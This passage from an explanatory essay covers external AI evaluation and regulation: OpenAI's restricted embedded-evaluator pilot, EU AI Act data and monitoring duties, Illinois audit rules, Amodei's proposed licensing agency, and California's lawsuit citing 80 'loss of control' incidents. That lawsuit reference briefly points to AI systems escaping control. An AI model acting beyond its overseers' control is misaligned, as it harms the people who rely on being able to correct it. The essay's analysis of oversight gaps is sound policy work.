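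Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

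OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of organizations and the fact that it invited them voluntarily, but argues that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead links the pilot to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

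A narrow assignment makes it easier to protect secrets and finish on time. Its weakness, like that of a published list of tasks, is that the company knows which parts of its work outsiders will inspect. Transluce's six weeks could not have ended by the end of November, so it was too early then to tell whether these evaluators would find failures that OpenAI had missed, or whether OpenAI would change a release in response.

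### Legal duties in the EU and Illinois

Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, but they must follow a law to keep selling where it applies. The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or other setting where people will use the system.

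This is a legal version of the demand that test data resemble deployment data. A developer who tested a hiring program only on French applications would have to justify selling it in Poland. Article 72 also requires developers to monitor a high-risk system after sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life.

These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, have applied since August 2025.

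For many of the listed uses, the developer checks its own compliance, so the checker has full access to the system but also an interest in passing. The developer could describe the intended purpose narrowly, collect data to match, and leave customers to use the product more widely. It could also write a long document about representative data without measuring how often the system fails in each setting. An inspector would learn more by asking for error rates from two or three customers than from such a document. The main duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on failures.

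Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of large AI developers. The Decoder lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the transparency bills that Anthropic has backed. A developer can't refuse a mandatory audit, but the requirement doesn't make the auditor independent if the developer can choose the firm, pay it and replace it after a bad report.

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He called for qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. His example was the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. A developer that skipped the tests then couldn't sell its model, so it would gain little by not looking for these risks. But the tests would delay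 every release and cost small companies proportionally more, and developers would learn what the agency measures and build models to pass.

### When penalties discourage looking

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawsuits make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, but they can also make it wary of looking for failures and recording them.

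Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by requiring all developers to run certain tests and keep certain records, then punishing them more for hiding a fault than for finding one. A developer that promptly reported and repaired a failure would pay a smaller penalty than one that hid it or never ran the test. The reduction in the penalty would have to be limited, or companies could release a model they knew to be dangerous, report the danger and simply pay the smaller amount.
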